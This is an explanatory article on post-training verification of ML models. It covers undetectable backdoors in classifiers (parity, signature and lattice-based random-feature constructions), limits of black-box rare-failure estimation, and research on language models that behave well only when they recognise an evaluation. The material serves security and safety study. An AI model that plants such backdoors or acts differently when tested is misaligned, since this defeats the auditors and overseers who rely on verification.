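# Can a trained model be verified as robust after training? What the impossibility arguments assume

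## What would a verifier have to show, and what can it see?

Post-hoc verification of a machine-learning model means checking a property of the model after training, using only the finished model. The verifier is the third party, or the algorithm acting for it, that checks the model and accepts or rejects it. Verification is needed whenever one party relies on a model that another party trained, which is common because few organisations have the data, hardware and expertise to train their own. Since 2022, cryptographers have asked what the relying party can establish if the trainer may be dishonest.

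*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard example. A bank hires an outside company, Snoogle, to train a loan classifier. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and approves or refuses the loan. The bank doesn't trust Snoogle, so it holds back some past applications with known outcomes, runs the classifier on them and counts the mistakes. This check is easy to run and hard for Snoogle to fake. But Snoogle may have built in a mechanism that approves any application with a secret pattern in its least significant digits, such as the last digits of the requested amount. It can then sell a "profile-cleaning" service, telling refused customers which digits to change. If ordinary applications almost never contain the pattern by chance, the bank's sample will almost certainly not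 include it.

Six AI companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post on a 3 December meeting. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

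### Models, failures and backdoors

Here, a model is a function h that takes an input x (a list of numbers) and returns an output h(x). In the loan case, the output is +1 for approval and −1 for refusal. The weights are the numbers inside the model that determine which function it computes. A training algorithm sets them from data and makes random choices along the way, such as the starting weights. These choices, called the training randomness, matter because a dishonest trainer can tamper with them and leave the data and the rest of the procedure untouched.

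An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the model's output wrongly changes. The size of the change can be measured in different ways, such as by the number of coordinates changed or by Euclidean length. For a chosen distance ‖x′ − x‖, a model h is robust at x within radius r if h(x′) = h(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r. It is unreasonable to require this at every input, because a classifier that approves some loans and refuses others has a decision boundary, and an applicant right beside it may rightly get a different answer with one more dollar of income. A robustness claim therefore has to specify a set of inputs and a radius.

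A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets whoever holds a secret change the model's output on inputs of their choice. The secret is the backdoor key, and the trigger is the input, or the change to an input, that activates the mechanism. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a glossary for the US standards institute NIST, adds that in practice the trigger must be rare in normal operation, because otherwise it would damage the model's everyday performance and make users suspicious.

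If Snoogle's altered digits get a loan approved that the bank should have refused, the altered application is also an adversarial example. Unlike ordinary adversarial examples, it works because the trainer deliberately put a mechanism in the model, and making one requires the key. Ordinary adversarial examples arise in training without anyone intending them, and anyone able to search for them may exploit them. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, the two also differ in size. In a model with d input coordinates, ordinary adversarial examples typically need a change of about √d, while their backdoors need only about d^ε for some small positive ε. With 10,000 coordinates and ε = 1/4, and ignoring constants, the changes are 100 and 10.

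The contrast is less clear than it looked in 2022. One of the 2022 backdoors relies for its secrecy on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in high-dimensional space. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, for this backdoor, an outsider without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. So a key doesn't always let its holder do something others can't. The bank would still have a classifier that any competent attacker can fool, but it could run the same attack itself and see the weakness.

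### Five claims a verifier might make

Suppose the bank hires a verifier. The verifier's report could make any of five claims, listed here roughly by how much they ask:

1. The tests found no failure.
2. On a stated distribution of inputs, failures are rarer than some probability p.
3. No failure lies within radius r of this particular input.
4. No input sets off hidden behaviour.
5. The model looks like the product of honest training, meaning the agreed training algorithm run with properly random choices.

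The bank wants assurance that no input sets off hidden behaviour. The evidence it can most easily get is a clean test record or a low failure rate, and these concern typical inputs. Vafa (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, a guest lecture at MIT, explains that accuracy describes average-case performance and implies nothing about the worst case, so a dishonest trainer can return a model that is accurate overall and wrong on the particular inputs that matter to the trainer.

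A toy backdoor from Goldwasser and colleagues illustrates the gap. It can be added to any working network whose input is a list of d numbers. The trainer divides the d positions into n groups, with n much smaller than d, and picks a secret random bit for each group. The trainer then adds a small circuit that checks whether the number of non-negative entries in each group is odd or even. If the result matches the secret bit in all n groups, the network outputs the sign of one designated coordinate instead of its normal answer. Otherwise, it behaves exactly as before.

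Anyone who knows the bits can easily use the backdoor. Flipping the sign of one number in a group switches the count between odd and even, so they flip one sign in each group that doesn't match and set the designated coordinate to the answer they want. This changes at most n + 1 coordinates, and only their signs.

Suppose the verifier tests this network with n = 2,048, a value the paper gives as an example. Any fixed input matches all the secret bits with probability 2⁻²⁰⁴⁸, or about one in 10⁶¹⁶. A billion tests chosen without knowledge of the bits will almost certainly find nothing, so the verifier can truthfully report a clean test record. For any distribution of inputs fixed before the trainer picked the bits, the expected failure rate, meaning the share of inputs that trigger the backdoor, is also 2⁻²⁰⁴⁸, far below any p that a bank would ask for.

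A guarantee around one input does no better. A typical input disagrees with the secret bits in about half of the groups, or about 1,024 of them, and each sign flip fixes only one group, so changing up to 500 coordinates can't activate the backdoor. If the original network was robust there, a proof that no failure lies within 500 changes would be correct, but the trigger would still exist further away. A wider radius would catch this particular backdoor, but the verifier doesn't know n. A large radius would also include applications that deserve different answers, so the comparison would stop making sense.

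So all three reports can be true of a model in which Snoogle can turn any refusal into an approval.

The most demanding report a verifier could sign is that the model looks honestly trained, because this covers the entire model, including weaknesses that nobody thought to name. If Snoogle ran the agreed algorithm with properly random choices, then nobody planted anything, though ordinary adversarial examples may remain. But a verifier who has just the finished model can judge how it looks but can't check how it was trained. The central result of the 2022 paper is that a model can pass every efficient test for honest training and still contain a backdoor. A verifier could therefore truthfully sign this report even if some input triggers hidden behaviour.

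### What the verifier can see and compute

A verifier that could read the weights would find the toy backdoor's extra circuit, so how much a verifier can detect depends on its access. Black-box access lets it send inputs and read outputs but not see the weights, while white-box access gives it the full description of the model, including the weights. In the work on undetectable backdoors, these terms describe what the detector can see, though some of the security literature uses them for what an attacker can see. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker kind of access, in which the detector learns only averages over the data distribution, such as the expected error. The bank's accuracy check uses only this weaker access.

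A verifier is sound if it never accepts a bad model and complete if it always accepts a good one. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Achieving both is difficult. Cryptographers usually relax both requirements to allow a small probability of error.

They also limit the verifier's computing time. Without a limit, the question is often different, because a detector with unlimited time could try every possible key. The limit depends on each construction's security parameter n, which the designer can raise to make the secret harder to guess. An algorithm is efficient, or polynomial-time, if its running time stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³, as n grows. It may also use randomness. Trying all 2ⁿ strings of n bits is not efficient.

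A probability is negligible if, for every polynomial p(n), it eventually falls below 1/p(n) and stays there. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n¹⁰ is not. The definition suits efficient algorithms because they can make only polynomially many attempts, and if each attempt has a negligible chance of success, the total probability of success is still negligible.

With these pieces it is possible to define what it means for two kinds of model to look the same. Let a detector A receive one model and answer 1 if it judges the model backdoored. Its advantage is the difference between two rates:

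| Pr[A answers 1 on a backdoored model] − Pr[A answers 1 on an honest model] |

A detector's advantage is the difference between the fraction of backdoored models it flags and the fraction of honest ones. A detector that flags 60% of backdoored models and 10% of honest ones has an advantage of 0.5. One that flags every model catches every backdoor but has an advantage of zero. The two kinds of model are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient detector has negligible advantage. This includes detectors that nobody has invented yet, so the failure of existing tools would not establish indistinguishability.

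### The definition of an undetectable backdoor

Goldwasser and colleagues build their definition from three efficient algorithms.

- Train is the honest training algorithm. It draws labelled examples from a data distribution D and returns a classifier h.
- Backdoor is the dishonest trainer's replacement. It draws from the same distribution and returns a classifier g together with a backdoor key.
- Activate takes an input x and the key and returns a new input x′, with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ γ for a fixed small distance γ, such that g(x′) = −g(x).

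The pair (Backdoor, Activate) is a backdoor if Activate succeeds on every input in a specified set. It is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every data distribution D, the classifiers that Backdoor returns are computationally indistinguishable from those that Train returns. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if this holds for efficient detectors that are not given the key and can only query the classifier, and white-box undetectable if it holds even when those detectors can read the classifier's full description.

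Under this definition, backdoored models must be about as accurate as honestly trained ones, since otherwise the bank could detect them by measuring accuracy on its held-out data. Undetectability is also relative to a particular Train, so if the bank and Snoogle never agreed on a training algorithm, there is no standard for whether Snoogle's model looks honestly trained. Finally, the definition concerns populations of models. A particular set of weights might have come from either the honest or the backdooring algorithm, so the definition compares how often a detector flags models from each.

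These results matter most for robustness. Suppose an ideal Train produces classifiers with no adversarial examples, and someone has an undetectable backdoor for it that works on every input. Every input to a backdoored classifier then has an adversarial example nearby. Suppose also that an efficient robustness verifier accepts at least 99% of the honest classifiers and at most 1% of the backdoored ones. Anyone could use it to detect backdoors by treating each rejection as an alarm, with an advantage of at least 0.98, which would contradict undetectability. An efficient verifier that accepts 99% of the honest classifiers must therefore accept very nearly 99% of the backdoored ones, so it can't be both sound and complete, even with a small allowance for error.

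The argument holds only if such a backdoor exists, which depends on the training algorithm, the verifier's access, and unproved assumptions about which problems are computationally hard. Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under assumptions that most cryptographers accepted in 2022, that black-box undetectable backdoors exist for every training procedure, and that white-box undetectable backdoors exist for certain networks with a single hidden layer.

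## How much can testing without the weights show?

A verifier without the weights can still send inputs and count failures. Suppose it draws N inputs independently from a fixed distribution and the model fails on none of them. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound on p is the value for which (1 − p)^N = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is about 3/N.

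Three million clean tests are compatible with a failure rate of one in a million. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how many queries the model receives. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates a language model's expected number of failures by multiplying the number of queries by the failure probability. At a billion queries a day, a rate of one in a million means 1,000 failures a day. The true number could be zero, but to lower the upper bound to one failure a day, the verifier would need three billion clean tests, as many queries as the model's users send in three days.

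Sampling one reply per request is a weak test of a language model, even for the requests tested. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a safe reply one time and a harmful one the next. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models that developers had trained to refuse them, using no tricks to get round the refusals. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, always picked the likeliest next word, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. For another model, Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

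When the true failure probability is far below 1/N, a tester will almost always see zero failures, so the count can hardly distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰ (Wu and Hilton, 2024, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*). Backdoor triggers can be far rarer than that, as the toy backdoor's was. Even if the odds were 2⁻¹²⁸, a tester running a billion random inputs a second for a century would have about one chance in 10²⁰ of finding the trigger. The 3/N bound also holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test inputs. Snoogle's customers include the trigger on purpose, so the model fails on all of their applications.

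### Choosing the queries

Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help a verifier detect the toy backdoor with n secret bits. Until a query matches all the bits, every answer is the one the original network would have given, so the verifier can't tell whether it is getting closer to the trigger. After q queries, its chance of having hit the trigger is at most q/2ⁿ. This argument doesn't need a hardness assumption, meaning an unproved belief that no efficient algorithm solves some problem.

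The toy backdoor is also weak because anyone who reads the network learns the secret bits and can use the backdoor, and anyone who knows the groups can work out all the bits from a single triggered input. Goldwasser and colleagues fixed this by replacing the bits with a digital signature, the tool that lets a phone check that a software update came from its manufacturer. In a signature scheme, the holder of a secret signing key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the public verification key can check whether a signature is valid for a message. The scheme is secure if every efficient algorithm without the signing key has only a negligible probability of producing a new valid pair of message and signature, even after it receives signatures on messages of its choice.

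The backdoored model treats one part of the input as a message and another part as a possible signature on it, with the backdoor key as the signing key. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever output the message specifies. Otherwise, it gives the same output as the original model.

Suppose an efficient tester could tell the two models apart by queries with advantage ε. The models agree on every input that lacks a valid signature, so the tester can distinguish them only by sending a validly signed input, and it must do so with probability at least ε. A forger who has only the public verification key can build the backdoored model, let the tester query it, and check each query for a valid signature. With probability at least ε, the forger finds one and has forged a signature without the signing key. If the signature scheme is secure, ε must therefore be negligible. Cryptographers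 call this kind of argument a reduction because it turns any solver of one problem (telling the models apart) into a solver of another (forging signatures).

The theorem assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, exist. Nobody has proved that they do, but cryptographers know how to build secure signatures from any one-way function, so the theorem doesn't depend on a particular problem, such as factoring, being hard. If someone found an efficient way to invert one candidate, a dishonest trainer could switch to another.

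The trainer adds the check to a finished classifier and needs neither the training data nor any understanding of how the classifier works. The theorem therefore covers every training procedure, and even those designed to produce robust models offer no protection. The input must be long enough to hold a signature. Embedding an n-bit signature changes up to n + 1 bits of the input, which is a tiny change to a photograph but possibly a large one to a five-field loan form.

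Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that the backdoor, unlike the toy version, is non-replicable. Seeing triggered inputs, even for applications the observer chose, doesn't help the observer make a new one. Their definition compares an attacker who can request triggered versions of any inputs with an attacker who has only the model. Both try to find two nearby inputs with different outputs, and the first can't reuse a triggered input it received. The backdoor is non-replicable if the first attacker's chance of success exceeds the second's by at most a negligible amount. The definition needs this comparison because the original model may have ordinary adversarial examples that anyone can find.

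The proof again relies on signatures being hard to forge, since a new triggered input would contain a new valid signature. This protects Snoogle's business, because a customer who has bought one cleaned profile can't make others. If the bank catches a fraudulent application, it has evidence that the backdoor exists but can't produce a second example.

All of this concerns a verifier who can only send queries. Goldwasser and colleagues accept that someone who reads the model may find the signature check, and they do not try to hide it. A reader who found it still could not produce an input that passes the check. The white-box undetectable backdoors in their paper use different constructions.

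### Tests that the model can recognise

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reaches a related conclusion about language models without relying on cryptography or a dishonest trainer. In its framework, a model has an inner disposition that determines how likely it is to take each action, given the conversation so far and a signal z. The signal is anything the model can observe that correlates with whether the conversation is a test, such as phrasing typical of benchmarks.

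The theorem assumes that the evaluator observes only a finite set of conversations, that dispositions may depend on z, and that there are two dispositions that act identically in all the tested conversations but differently in some others. No test confined to the tested conversations can tell these two dispositions apart, because the probability of any transcript is a product of the evaluator's step probabilities and the model's, averaged over z, and every factor is the same for both dispositions.

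The theorem follows almost directly from the third assumption. If two models act identically in every tested conversation, tests can't separate them, whether or not either model can recognise a test. Santos-Grueiro describes the theorem as "not intended as a universal impossibility result". The harder question is whether real models are likely to satisfy the assumption, and a model's ability to recognise tests matters here. If the tests were a random sample of real use and looked no different from it, a model that often misbehaved in use would misbehave in some of the tests too, and the 3/N bound would apply. If the model can respond to a difference between tests and real use, clean test results no longer bound how often it misbehaves in use.

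A toy example in the same paper compares three agents that must cross a grid containing lava. Visible guardrails line the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but in only half of the layouts the agents meet later. The first agent avoids lava everywhere. The second has learned to follow guardrails and fails without them. The third prefers short routes, but keeps to the safe path when guardrails are plentiful and takes a risky shortcut otherwise. All three would look the same in the tests, though only the third has anything like a hidden objective. An evaluator who thought to remove some guardrails could expose the second and third agents.

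Santos-Grueiro also bounds how far behaviour in tests and in use can diverge. Let R record whether a situation is a test or real use, with even odds, and let Z be everything the model can observe. The model can respond to R only through Z. If V is the largest gap between the two settings in the probability of any kind of action, then

| V ≤ √(2 · I(Z; R)) |

where I(Z; R) is the mutual information, a measure of how much Z reveals about R. In the natural unit, the nat, a perfect giveaway is worth about 0.69. A leak of 0.01 nats allows a gap of up to 14 percentage points. To exclude a gap of one in a million by this bound, the evaluator would have to keep the leak below 5 × 10⁻¹³ nats. (A tighter calculation, for behaviour that never appears in the tests, requires only about 3.5 × 10⁻⁷.) It is hard to see how anyone could establish either figure for a realistic test, so the bound is more useful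 for common misbehaviour than for rare misbehaviour.

Santos-Grueiro shows that models can behave this way. Ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-3.2-3B, another small open model, produced a version that complied perfectly when the prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation and behaved differently when the prompt only implied one. Such models are therefore easy to make on purpose, but the experiment doesn't show how often training produces them by accident.

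A signature backdoor is an extreme case of the same problem. A valid signature shows that an input isn't a test, and no evaluator can forge one, so making the tests more realistic doesn't help.

### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

Ordinary tests can show signs of some rare failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) look for these signs in a query's elicitation probability, the probability that a random reply to the query shows the unwanted behaviour. A query whose replies have all been safe so far may still have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand, and such probabilities indicate how high the elicitation probability of the worst query in a larger set might be.

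The researchers convert each p to a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ approaches a straight line aψ + b as ψ grows. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to higher scores. Their forecast for the worst of n queries is the score at which the line corresponds to a share of 1/n.

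In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues used queries meant to extract instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the dangerous errors, and 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which requires access to the model's output probabilities as well as its text. In a smaller test that sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query's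 elicitation probability would exceed one half.

The researchers checked the forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. The forecasts also assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and that ten points are enough to find the line. The first assumption looks fragile. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to trick the model being tested, the probability of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request, about belittling someone because of their gender, the estimate for Microsoft's model Phi-4 went from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³. A modest change in how users phrase requests could therefore make a forecast inaccurate.

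*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes models so that the same forecasting method predicts their worst cases more accurately. This could help a verifier who trusts the trainer, but a dishonest trainer could presumably fine-tune a model to make the forecasts reassuring instead of accurate.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (September 2026), Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues estimate how often a model produces extremely long replies, using only prompts and the model's replies. They start with random prompts, keep those with the longest replies, and make small variations on them, rejecting any variation whose reply falls below the current length threshold. Then they raise the threshold and repeat. They multiply the shares that pass each stage to estimate the overall probability, so if one prompt in ten passes at each of five stages, the estimate is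 10⁻⁵. They obtained estimates for models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 evaluations. However, the prompts come from an artificial distribution built from random points in another model's vocabulary space, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in actual use.

The theorem implies that neither approach can reveal a signature backdoor. A forecast based on queries is the output of an efficient algorithm with black-box access, so it can't differ noticeably between the original and the backdoored model. An input with half of a valid signature gets the same answer as an input with none, so Jones and colleagues would have no near misses to extrapolate from, and the staged search would have no partial success to build on.

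Researchers who can see inside a model can estimate the probability of rare harmful replies from fewer samples. Angell and colleagues build a deliberately unsafe version of a model by shifting its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They sample replies from the unsafe version and weight each harmful one by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the unsafe version. With this technique, called importance sampling, they estimated probabilities around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples and matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

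Wu and Hilton studied much rarer events in much smaller models, with one to four layers. They picked output words that the model produced with probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ on random inputs, measured these probabilities with about 4.3 billion runs, and then had each method estimate them with only 65,536. The best methods searched for inputs that led to the word and corrected for the bias this introduced. Another method, which didn't search, split the activations from ordinary inputs into two components, treated these as independent, and combined every first component with every second one to create about 4.3 billion artificial cases. It did worse than searching but better than plain sampling.

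The ranking has since become less clear. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same benchmark and found that the search methods often estimated exactly zero for the rarest words, while recombination tended to overestimate. Their method, a staged search through activations, gave less biased but more scattered estimates, and the best method depended on how heavily the scoring penalised underestimates. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, the reference values are based on about four observed cases and have an uncertainty of 48%. Parulekar and Liu say their estimates are diagnostic evidence and can't certify safety.

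Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that avoid searching. In one of their examples, which is relevant to backdoors, a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a standard way of scrambling data. Nobody can feasibly find an input that leads to a chosen output, but anyone can easily estimate that output's probability by treating the hash as random. Similarly, someone who found a signature check inside a model could estimate how often random inputs pass it. The estimate would be correct and extremely small, but of little use to the bank, because whoever holds the signing key can pass the check every time.

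## Why would detecting a backdoor in the weights break a hardness assumption?

A verifier that reads the weights can spot the signature backdoor, because honest training doesn't produce signature checks. To escape such a verifier, a backdoor must keep the network's usual architecture and make its weights look like those from honest training. Goldwasser and colleagues built such a backdoor for a training method that fills most of the network with random numbers. The dishonest trainer follows the method on the agreed data and changes only how it draws the random numbers.

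### A network with a random hidden layer

Rahimi and Recht introduced the method, random Fourier features, in 2007 as a cheap substitute for a slower kind of classifier. The network has a single hidden layer of m neurons. For each neuron i, the trainer draws a vector gᵢ with one entry for each of the d input coordinates. The entries are independent draws from the standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The trainer also draws a number bᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1. Given an input x, the neuron outputs

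| φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) |

Here ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the inner product of the two vectors: multiply each entry of gᵢ by the matching entry of x and add up the results. The classifier takes a weighted vote of the neurons and returns its sign:

| h(x) = sgn(w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x)) |

Training sets only the vote weights w₁ to wₘ and leaves the vectors gᵢ and the numbers bᵢ as the trainer drew them. The theorem holds for any efficient method of choosing the vote weights, including methods designed to make the vote robust.

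The backdoor relies on the cosine repeating. Adding 1 to ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ leaves the neuron's output unchanged, and adding 1/2 reverses its sign. For example, the neuron outputs 0.81 when the sum is 0.1, and −0.81 when the sum is 0.6 or 7.6. Suppose Snoogle knew a vector k, the backdoor key, whose inner product with every gᵢ was a whole number plus one half. Adding k to a refused application would reverse the output of every neuron, so the vote would reverse too and the bank would approve the loan.

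If the gᵢ are drawn honestly, there is almost certainly no key of reasonable length. For example, the inner products of the gᵢ with a vector of length 20 have a standard deviation of 20, so their fractional parts are spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. Adding that vector would reverse some neurons, barely affect others and leave the outcome of the vote to chance. Snoogle therefore chooses the key k first, then draws each gᵢ from the Gaussian distribution restricted to vectors whose inner product with k is close to a whole number plus one half.

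### Gaussian pancakes

Snoogle's vectors lie in thin, evenly spaced layers along the direction of the key and look like ordinary Gaussian vectors in every other direction. Bruna, Regev and colleagues call these layers "Gaussian pancakes" in *Continuous LWE* (2020).

The key has n non-zero entries in random positions, and its length is 2√n. Snoogle can set n to any fixed root of d. With d = 10,000 and n = √d = 100, the key has length 20 and changes 100 of the 10,000 coordinates by about 2 each. The layers are then 1/20 apart, so about 40 of them fit within one standard deviation of the centre. Anyone reading the weights sees a table with 10,000 columns of what looks like Gaussian noise.

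A smaller n makes the change to the input less noticeable, but it also weakens the secrecy guarantee, which rests on a problem in n dimensions. If Snoogle chose n = 10, the proof wouldn't protect it in practice, because computers easily solve the relevant lattice problems in 10 dimensions. An auditor would still have to find the 10 positions among 10,000, which might be hard, but the proof doesn't show that it is.

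The reversal is not exact because the inner products are only close to a whole number plus one half. Suppose each inner product is within δ of its target, and the vote weights are scaled so that their squares add up to 1. If the vote total on x is S, the total on x + k is −S with an error of at most 2π√m · δ. With 10,000 neurons and δ = 10⁻⁶, the error is below 0.001, so the decision flips for every input whose vote total is more than 0.001 from zero.

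Goldwasser and colleagues therefore assume that the absolute value of the vote total on every valid input exceeds some fixed inverse power of m. They can then choose δ small enough to flip every decision. If only some inputs meet this condition, the backdoor works on those. The other inputs lie very close to the decision boundary, where standard searches for adversarial examples would easily succeed without a key.

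Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to copy. Anyone who sees the same application before and after Snoogle's change can subtract one from the other to get k, then use it on any other application. The bank could also use k as evidence by computing its inner product with each gᵢ. It would find thousands of results whose fractional parts cluster around the same value, which honest random draws would essentially never produce. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor for a natural training method can be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

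### Continuous learning with errors

An auditor without the key has to distinguish Gaussian pancakes from ordinary Gaussian vectors. Bruna and colleagues connected this task to learning with errors (LWE), the problem behind much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers. In LWE, the solver receives many linear equations in n unknown numbers, with arithmetic that wraps around like a clock and a small error in each equation. Ordinary elimination would recover the unknowns if the equations were exact, but nobody knows an efficient method that works with the errors.

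The continuous version uses real numbers. Fix a secret direction u, which is a vector of length 1 in n dimensions, and a number L. Each sample is a pair (y, z), where y is a Gaussian vector and

| z = the fractional part of L⟨y, u⟩ + e |

The error e is a small Gaussian number of typical size β. The solver must distinguish such pairs from pairs in which z is a random number between 0 and 1, independent of y.

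The reduction to pancakes keeps only the pairs in which z is close to 1/2, then discards z. If z was a noisy inner product, the remaining vectors y form pancakes with key L·u. If z was random, it was independent of y, so the remaining vectors are ordinary Gaussian vectors. Anyone who can efficiently tell pancakes from Gaussian vectors can therefore solve continuous LWE.

Bruna and colleagues show that when the errors are small, a test that uses the secret direction can tell a single pancake vector from a Gaussian one with an advantage above one half. An auditor with unlimited time could try directions one after another until finding one along which the vectors form layers, so the backdoor stays secret only because the auditor's computing time is limited.

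That secrecy depends on the errors. Without them, an auditor could use LLL, a standard algorithm for finding fairly short lattice vectors, to find whole-number multiples of the samples whose sum is almost zero. The inner product of this sum with the key is too small to wrap around, so it gives the auditor an ordinary equation about the key. Repeating this n times gives enough equations to solve for the key's direction. The errors prevent this because the large multiples magnify them until they swamp the equation.

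LLL works only when the error is zero or exponentially small, so Snoogle must avoid making the pancakes too thin. They must still be thin enough for the trigger to work. An error that shrinks like a fixed power of 1/n satisfies both requirements.

### Turning a detector into a solver

Suppose someone has built an efficient detector for these backdoors. The following procedure uses it to tell pancakes from Gaussian vectors, starting with m vectors of n entries each, all from the same unknown source.

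1. Choose n of the d input positions at random. Put the entries of each vector in those positions and fill the remaining positions with fresh Gaussian numbers.
2. Use the resulting vectors as g₁ to gₘ, and draw b₁ to bₘ at random.
3. Draw training data and train the vote weights by the honest method.
4. Give the finished network and the training data to the detector. If it answers "backdoored", answer "pancakes"; otherwise, answer "Gaussian".

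If the vectors were Gaussian, the network comes from exactly the same distribution as an honestly trained one. If they were pancakes, it comes from exactly the same distribution as Snoogle's. The procedure never needs to know which. It is right whenever the detector is right, so

| advantage in telling pancakes from Gaussian vectors = the detector's advantage |

The argument applies to any detector that runs in polynomial time, however it works. The detector could compute statistics of the weights, search for triggers, or be a neural network trained on thousands of honest and backdoored examples.

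Disclosing the random choices wouldn't help the bank, since the weights already contain the gᵢ and bᵢ. Even a proof that Snoogle ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data wouldn't rule out a backdoor unless it also showed that the random numbers were properly random.

The solver can use even a weak detector by testing many networks, as long as the detector's advantage isn't negligible. Suppose the detector flags 99% of backdoored networks and 5% of honest ones. The solver can build 100 networks from separate batches of vectors, rotating each batch at random before the first step to give it a fresh secret direction. The detector will flag about 99 of the networks if the source produces pancakes and about 5 if it doesn't, so the solver can be almost certain of the answer. A detector with a much smaller advantage would require more repetitions.

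### From pancakes to lattices

A lattice is the set of all integer combinations of n basis vectors. A lattice has many bases, and its short vectors may be hard to find from a basis of long, nearly parallel vectors. The proof uses two versions of this difficulty, both with an approximation factor α that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

- GapSVP, the gap shortest vector problem, gives the solver a lattice and a length ℓ. The solver must decide whether the shortest non-zero vector is shorter than ℓ or at least αℓ long. Cases in between don't count.
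- SIVP, the shortest independent vectors problem, asks for n lattice vectors pointing in genuinely different directions (none is a combination of the others). Each may be at most α times as long as the longest vector in the best possible set.

Bruna and colleagues show how a quantum computer can solve both, given a solver for continuous LWE. Their reduction starts with a point t close to a lattice, and the goal is to find the offset, the small vector from the nearest lattice point to t. Every lattice has a dual, a second lattice whose vectors have whole-number inner products with all the vectors of the first. For any vector y in the dual, the lattice point nearest to t contributes a whole number to ⟨y, t⟩, so the fractional part of ⟨y, t⟩ depends only on the offset.

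Anyone can therefore compute the fractional part of ⟨y, offset⟩ without knowing the offset. Adding Gaussian noise to y and to the result blurs the grid structure of the dual, and the pairs become continuous LWE samples whose secret direction is the direction of the offset. The LWE solver then makes it possible to find the offset. A quantum procedure that Regev developed in 2005 uses this ability to produce shorter vectors in the dual lattice. The reduction alternates between the two steps until the vectors are short enough to solve GapSVP and SIVP. The quantum step loses a factor of about √n each time, so the reduction needs L to be at least 2√n to compensate. Snoogle's key has length 2√n for the same reason.

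The white-box theorem assumes that at least one of GapSVP and SIVP has no efficient quantum algorithm. An efficient detector would lead to efficient quantum algorithms for both problems, so the hardness of either one is enough to rule it out. The assumption concerns the worst case, so an algorithm must handle every lattice to count as a solution. The theorem would hold even if most lattices were easy, as long as some were hard. This is attractive for cryptography because the theorem bases the secrecy of randomly chosen keys on the difficulty of the hardest lattices.

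A more reliable trigger requires a stronger hardness assumption. The reduction solves the lattice problems with an approximation factor of roughly n/β, and a larger factor makes them easier. If Snoogle reduces the error β to make the trigger more reliable, the theorem relies on an easier problem being hard.

The quantum step also weakens the conclusion, because a detector that runs on an ordinary computer would give only a quantum algorithm for lattice problems. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) removes this step by reducing ordinary LWE directly to continuous LWE. Combined with earlier work, this reduction shows that an efficient solver for continuous LWE would also solve worst-case lattice problems without a quantum computer. Nobody has proved, however, that these problems are hard.

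### Sound verifiers and useful ones

Suppose the bank's verifier accepts 95% of honestly trained random-feature networks and only 1% of backdoored ones. Its advantage as a detector is the difference between these rates, 0.94. If the hardness assumption is true, no efficient verifier can maintain these rates as n grows.

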